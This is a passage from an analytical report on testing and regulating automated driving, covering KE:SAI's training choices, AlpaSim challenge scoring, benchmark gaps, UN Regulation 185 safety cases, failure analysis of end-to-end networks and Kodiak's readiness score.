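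KE:SAI trains its network in stages, initially withholding inputs that the network could use as shortcuts. The network first learns perception without the car's speed. It then learns to plan with the speed, but without points marking the intended route. It receives up to three route points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, only in the last stage, because a network can learn to steer towards such points even when one lies off the road. Training hides each point 91% of the time, so all three are missing in about 75% of examples (0.91³). The network also receives a front-camera image from one second earlier, which lets it detect motion in the scene without relying only on the car's speed.

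At a fork where half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, a network that minimises its average error may plan a path between the two roads. KE:SAI instead used flow matching, the method Alpamayo uses to generate paths, because it can learn both routes and then pick one.

The result shows that a small network with carefully designed training can beat a much larger one in a simulator. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of written reasons or of the 80,000 hours of data. About seven hours of KE:SAI's training data also came from AlpaSim's own training scenes. KE:SAI's comparison of training methods is more useful. With the same amount of computing, holding back the route points until the last stage worked better than supplying them from the start.

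KE:SAI also helps NVIDIA and HKU run a public competition in AlpaSim, with hidden scenes from nine countries in one of its two tracks. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) reports several problems with the scoring. In an earlier version, a car could break the rules in some scenes even if it followed the recorded human path, and the nuPlan track did not check whether cars left the road. In October, the organisers corrected another fault that had produced false failures and rescored the existing entries. After objections to the timing of KE:SAI's release, they gave teams on the nuPlan track until 16 November to build on it. Because its entries and corrections are public, the competition is a better basis for comparison than a company's own test, but small differences in score should be treated with caution.

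### Weather, rare events and hardware faults

None of these benchmarks properly tests driving in bad weather. nuPlan and Gigaflow supply positions instead of images, so rain cannot hide anything from the planner. Rowe and colleagues' box world cannot represent weather, lighting, debris or unusual obstacles. Simulators that rebuild recorded scenes can show rain if the original drive was wet, but their images may not affect the software as real rain would. The same uncertainty applies to Waabi World. Loss of grip is missing too. nuPlan moves the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which assumes that the tyres never slide, so a planner is not penalised for following too closely for a wet road.

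The tests are also too short to measure how often rare events happen. Dauner and colleagues' 1,118 scenarios last less than five hours in total, so a planner that had no collisions in them would only have been shown to collide less than about once every hour and a half. Waymax's 44,097 scenarios each cover less than 100 metres, which adds up to less than 2,800 miles. That is enough to rank planners but far too little to measure the risk of serious crashes.

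Even in a billion miles of simulated driving, cars encounter only what the simulator contains. Gigaflow represents every fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle, so its network may learn to steer around a fallen tree the size of a vehicle, but not to judge whether a cardboard box is safe to drive over.

Hardware faults get even less attention. Gigaflow adds random errors to the car's position and motion, a much milder problem than a frozen camera, an overloaded computer or a brake that pulls to one side. Li and colleagues came closest to testing a real fault when they gave VAD blank images. VAD still produced plausible paths, and its open-loop score barely worsened. On the road, a car in that condition should warn its driver or stop. A closed-loop benchmark could test this by cutting off a camera partway through a scene and scoring whether the car comes to a safe stop.

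## Safety cases and the UN regulation on automated driving

Regulators must decide whether a driverless vehicle may use public roads, even though no existing benchmark properly tests rain, rare events or a failed camera. Under new UN rules, the manufacturer must argue in a safety case that its system is safe enough, and an authority examines the argument. The rules apply to systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that prompt a person to take over at the domain's limits.

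### One set of requirements in two legal forms

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulation, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two versions with largely the same technical content. One is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that each country can turn into national law. The EU, the UK, the US, China, Japan and seven other countries voted for it and three abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

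The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which binds the countries that apply it. These countries also recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer doesn't need a separate one for each country. The regulation is not yet in force and can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

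### What a manufacturer has to supply

The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview of the drafts, the manufacturer must support this with a documented safety case and a safety management system, which is the set of processes it uses to find hazards, control software changes and check its own work. Tests must include simulation, track driving and real roads. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

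The authority audits the company as well as the vehicle. The company audit could catch problems that no driving test would reveal, such as Uber's weak oversight of its operators before the Tempe crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on these audits and reports than on strict tests with pass marks.

How safe an automated system looks depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average drivers, including drunk ones. If competent and careful drivers crash half as often as average, Waymo's rate is still 64% below theirs. On the same assumption, a system that crashes 30% less often than average would crash 40% more often than competent and careful drivers. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they define and apply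 the competent and careful driver standard, and does not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore meet the standard with quite different levels of safety.

### The requirements on simulation

The template requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. GlobalAutoRegs lists this clause among the final amendments of June 2026. According to Elliot London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft also requires manufacturers to state their assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate the numerical error and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators, so he has an interest in strict rules, but these duties address a real weakness in the evidence companies publish.

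Suppose a simulated truck stops four metres short of a stalled car. When the manufacturer repeats the manoeuvre on a dry track, the real truck travels on average half a metre further than the simulated one before stopping, with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, the real truck would hit the car in about 1% of such runs. If the simulated margin were only two metres, it would hit the car in 16%. These tests don't cover wet tarmac, so the documented scope should exclude rain until the manufacturer repeats them on a wet track. Waabi's 99.7% realism score would not be enough evidence by itself, because it is an average over many scenes.

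The draft sets no minimum level of realism. London explains that quality must be in proportion to the risk, and suggests that the draft omits a threshold because simulators are so hard to compare. This is reasonable, but it leaves the assessor to judge how much realism is enough. The same difficulty has come up in UN talks on letting simulation replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants have yet to settle levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications authorities would need.

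### How much of the operating domain the tests cover

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the clauses of Regulation 185 on test scenarios. The manufacturer's scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations and system failures, and the manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD is the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive). Assessors then judge "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars (virtual, track, real-world)", so a gap in the track tests can be acceptable if simulation fills it convincingly.

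Real-world testing is one of the three pillars, so Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. But mileage alone clearly isn't enough. Tests must also include conditions at and beyond the edge of the operating domain. For a truck approved for moderate rain, this should mean showing what it does when a storm hits between exits.

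The manufacturer chooses how to measure coverage, and the reported coverage can be high even when few combinations of conditions have been tested. For example, a manufacturer might describe each scene by ten features, such as weather, lighting and type of road user, with five possible values for each. That gives almost 9.8 million combinations. Fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different features at least once, so the manufacturer could report 100% coverage of pairs after testing about 0.0005% of the combinations.

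The scene in Tempe was difficult because it combined at least three features: a person on foot, a bicycle and a crossing point away from any crosswalk. A set of tests could include a pedestrian with a bicycle at a crosswalk, a cyclist crossing mid-block and a pedestrian crossing mid-block, and still omit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across mid-block. Including every combination of three values would take a few hundred tests, which is a small number for a simulator. An assessor should therefore ask what the percentage measures before giving it any weight.

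### Explainability and end-to-end systems

The regulation doesn't favour either a modular or an end-to-end design. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the regulation's approach as technology-neutral and based on performance. Experts working on the UN rules have since considered end-to-end systems specifically. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their common views, Regulation 185 is generally applicable to these systems, they should not be treated as a special case, and explainability and root-cause analysis are important.

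Japan wants to go further and explore explainability as a basis for finding the cause of a failure and correcting it. It has proposed discussing amendments to the regulation or changes to the guidance. The present text therefore probably doesn't require a network's reasons to be readable, and a black box can apparently gain approval if the manufacturer's other evidence is strong enough.

Even so, a readable design should make approval easier, because after a crash the developer can show an authority which stage failed and how it was fixed, as Uber could after its crash in Tempe.

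The template also requires recording images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, this window would have covered the whole time since radar first detected the woman. But the images would not have shown that the software kept changing its classification of her, which investigators learned from the intermediate outputs.

### Rules in the EU, the UK, the US and China

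The EU already has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. They require a safety management system and in-use reporting, and set criteria for assessing simulator results. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after adoption.

The UK has backed the UN rules, and Gardner expects them to help manufacturers deploy vehicles there. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses almost the same standard as the UN rules, that of a "careful and competent" human driver.

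The US is not bound by Regulation 185, and Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that the country had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force. Its vote for the template is less binding. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to begin incorporating part or all of the template into national law, and must explain in writing if they decide they cannot.

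China had finished drafting a mandatory national standard by June 2026 and was putting it through approval. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that the standard covers the core of the UN template, adds more detailed requirements for different levels of automation and introduces standard test scenarios. These scenarios let an authority compare systems directly, which is difficult when each company chooses its own tests, but developers can train for a published test.

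Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised) come under a separate UN regulation, No. 171. Its text on EUR-Lex makes drivers responsible for the vehicle at all times and requires them to monitor it permanently. It also has an annex on the credibility of simulators. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed wider rules for these systems, allowing features that had been restricted. The European Transport Safety Council objected, calling the technology risky in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A manufacturer could use the same network in supervised and automated vehicles, but it would need different evidence for each. For a supervised car, it needs to show that drivers catch the software's mistakes. That is doubtful if drivers get no warning in glare or fog, the problem US regulators are investigating at Tesla.

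### Standards for learned components

Engineers also rely on technical standards when they build a safety case. *HySAFE-AI*, an NVIDIA study by Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), reviews how several of these standards treat AI. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic and software faults in cars, has no guidance specific to AI. ISO 21448 deals with systems that are unsafe even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, including data quality, uncertainty and robustness.

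ISO 26262 covers faults such as a frozen camera, while ISO 21448 applies if the camera works but glare hides a pedestrian. If the network misses the pedestrian because its training data contains too few pedestrians at night, the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 is the most useful. The software failure in Tempe falls mostly under ISO 21448, because the sensors worked and the code did what its designers intended.

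Pitale and colleagues find that these standards provide a starting point but lack specific provisions for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind recent end-to-end systems. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 requires safety analysis in every phase of development, but its guidance on which methods to use is not binding.

UL 4600, an American standard for safety cases, was first published in 2020. It doesn't prescribe an architecture, so a developer can use it for a learned system if the argument and evidence are good enough. Its principal author, Phil Koopman, doubted that Waymo's old safety data would apply if the company switched to end-to-end learning. The same objection applies to any safety case built on evidence from earlier software, unless the developer can show that the changes don't matter.

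### One hazard in a modular pipeline

Safety engineers commonly use two methods to work out how a system could fail. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list what could go wrong in each part and rate it from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

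Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in heavy spray and the car brakes too late. For a modular pipeline, the analysis might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Stage | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Spray hides her until she is close | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 |
| Prediction | A new label erases her tracking history | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |
| Planning | The chosen path leaves her too little room | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
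| Control | The brake command goes out late | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

Engineers would start with perception, perhaps by adding radar or slowing the car in spray.

The other method, fault tree analysis, starts from the accident and works backwards. Any one of the four failures is enough to make the main system brake too late, so the probability of late braking is roughly the sum of theirs. If they occur in 30, 10, 8 and 2 of every 100,000 such encounters, the total is 50, or one in 2,000. A separate emergency brake that fails one time in 50 would reduce this to one in 100,000.

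That calculation assumes the failures are independent. If the same spray blinds the emergency brake in half of the 30 perception failures, the car hits the pedestrian in about 15 of every 100,000 encounters, or one in 6,500. The tree is still useful because it shows engineers where the shared cause enters, and they can then measure how often it occurs.

### The same hazard in an end-to-end network

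In a conventional fault tree, the whole network would be a single box marked "brakes too late". Pitale and colleagues explain that this box is hard to divide further because the two methods assume that a part either works or fails, that causes can be traced to effects, and that behaviour is stable over time. But in a large network, information is spread over many internal numbers, millions of parameters interact, and the response to a pedestrian may depend on everything the cameras recorded in the preceding seconds.

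They respond by dividing the network into the blocks its designers used and listing failures typical of AI for each. Their example is a reference design that they assembled from two published models, GenAD and Wayve's video generator GAIA-2, and not the software of a production car. It compresses camera images into internal numbers, predicts future scenes by repeatedly removing noise (the step a "denoiser" performs), and plans a path. These are some of their ratings, with the RPN before and after they add safeguards:

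| Block | Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN before | RPN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over time | Mispredicts road users' motion in bad weather | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data | Lacks new road users such as e-scooters | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Denoiser | Produces obstacles that don't exist | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 | 54 |
| Trajectory planner | Plans physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |
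| Training data | Contains wrong labels or calibration | 10 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 40 |

The pedestrian in the spray belongs in the first row, where the safeguard is a check that predictions stay consistent from one moment to the next. Such a check might well have caught the changing predictions in Tempe. But if a network steadily predicts that the pedestrian will stay on the kerb, the check passes those predictions because they are consistent.

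The fall in RPN from 252 to 63 is based on expert judgement, as Pitale and colleagues did not measure how many failures the safeguards catch. Every improvement comes from lowering the detection rating to 1, the best possible value. If the consistency check lowered that rating only from 4 to 3, the RPN would still be 189.

Some of the changes also seem to be made to the wrong rating. For example, one proposed measure for e-scooters is to continually add new cases to the training data. This should make the failure rarer, but in the table only the detection rating improves, while the occurrence rating stays the same.

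In either kind of system, multiplying the ratings can give a severe failure a low priority. Wrong labels in the training data have the maximum severity of 10 but the lowest RPN in the table, so a team that worked strictly in order of RPN would deal last with a failure that could kill someone.

The most useful result from Pitale and colleagues is their final design. A monitor estimates how uncertain the network is, and another component rejects trajectories that break written rules or the laws of physics. An arbitrator then picks the trajectory with the highest confidence from those that pass. A mistake by the network can therefore cause a crash only if a check also fails. The design resembles Waymo's safety layer and NVIDIA's arrangement in the Mercedes CLA and, like them, can fail if the network and the checks share an error. The extra computation can also delay the car's response.

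To use the method, an analyst must know how the network's blocks connect, even though nobody can interpret the numbers inside them. Pitale and colleagues call this requirement architectural transparency. An outside assessor would need the developer's cooperation to apply the method to a commercial system.

### Kodiak's readiness score

Kodiak AI, a developer of self-driving trucks, publishes a running score called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, the percentage of claims and supporting evidence in its safety case that Kodiak considers materially complete. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the score for driverless highway trucking rose from 84% in February 2026 to 93% at the end of August. Founder Don Burnette expected to finish the case and launch the service before the end of the year.

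The measure tracks the company's progress on its own argument, not the truck's safety. A score of 99% doesn't mean that the truck handles 99% of situations or is 99% as safe as a human driver. In a safety case with 1,000 equally weighted claims, it would mean that ten were unfinished. Those ten might all concern minor documentation, or one might be the claim that the truck stops for a stationary vehicle at night. By the end of August, most of the remaining work was final verification and validation, the work most likely to show that a claim is false.

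The score also depends on which claims Kodiak includes. If the company had completed 930 of 1,000 claims, its score would be 93%. Discovering a hazard that required 50 new claims would lower the score to 89%, even though the company would understand the risks better, while a company that never looked for the hazard would stay at 93%.

Even a complete safety case can be wrong. If its main claim holds only when 200 narrower claims are all true, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Safety cases can do better by supporting important claims with several kinds of evidence, but an outsider can't tell from a percentage whether Kodiak has done this.

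At the end of June, Kodiak had 35 trucks running with nobody in the cab in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. They use the same core architecture that Kodiak plans to use on highways, so this experience supports claims about the reliability of the computers and backup systems. It is much weaker evidence that the trucks can handle merging traffic at 65 mph, for which Kodiak needs the separate long-haul safety case.

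Under Regulation 185, an approval authority would examine the claims behind a score like this and could reject the safety case if the tests covered too little of the operating domain. Kodiak could give outsiders some of the same protection by publishing its main claims, the evidence for each, and the test results that would make it withdraw a claim.
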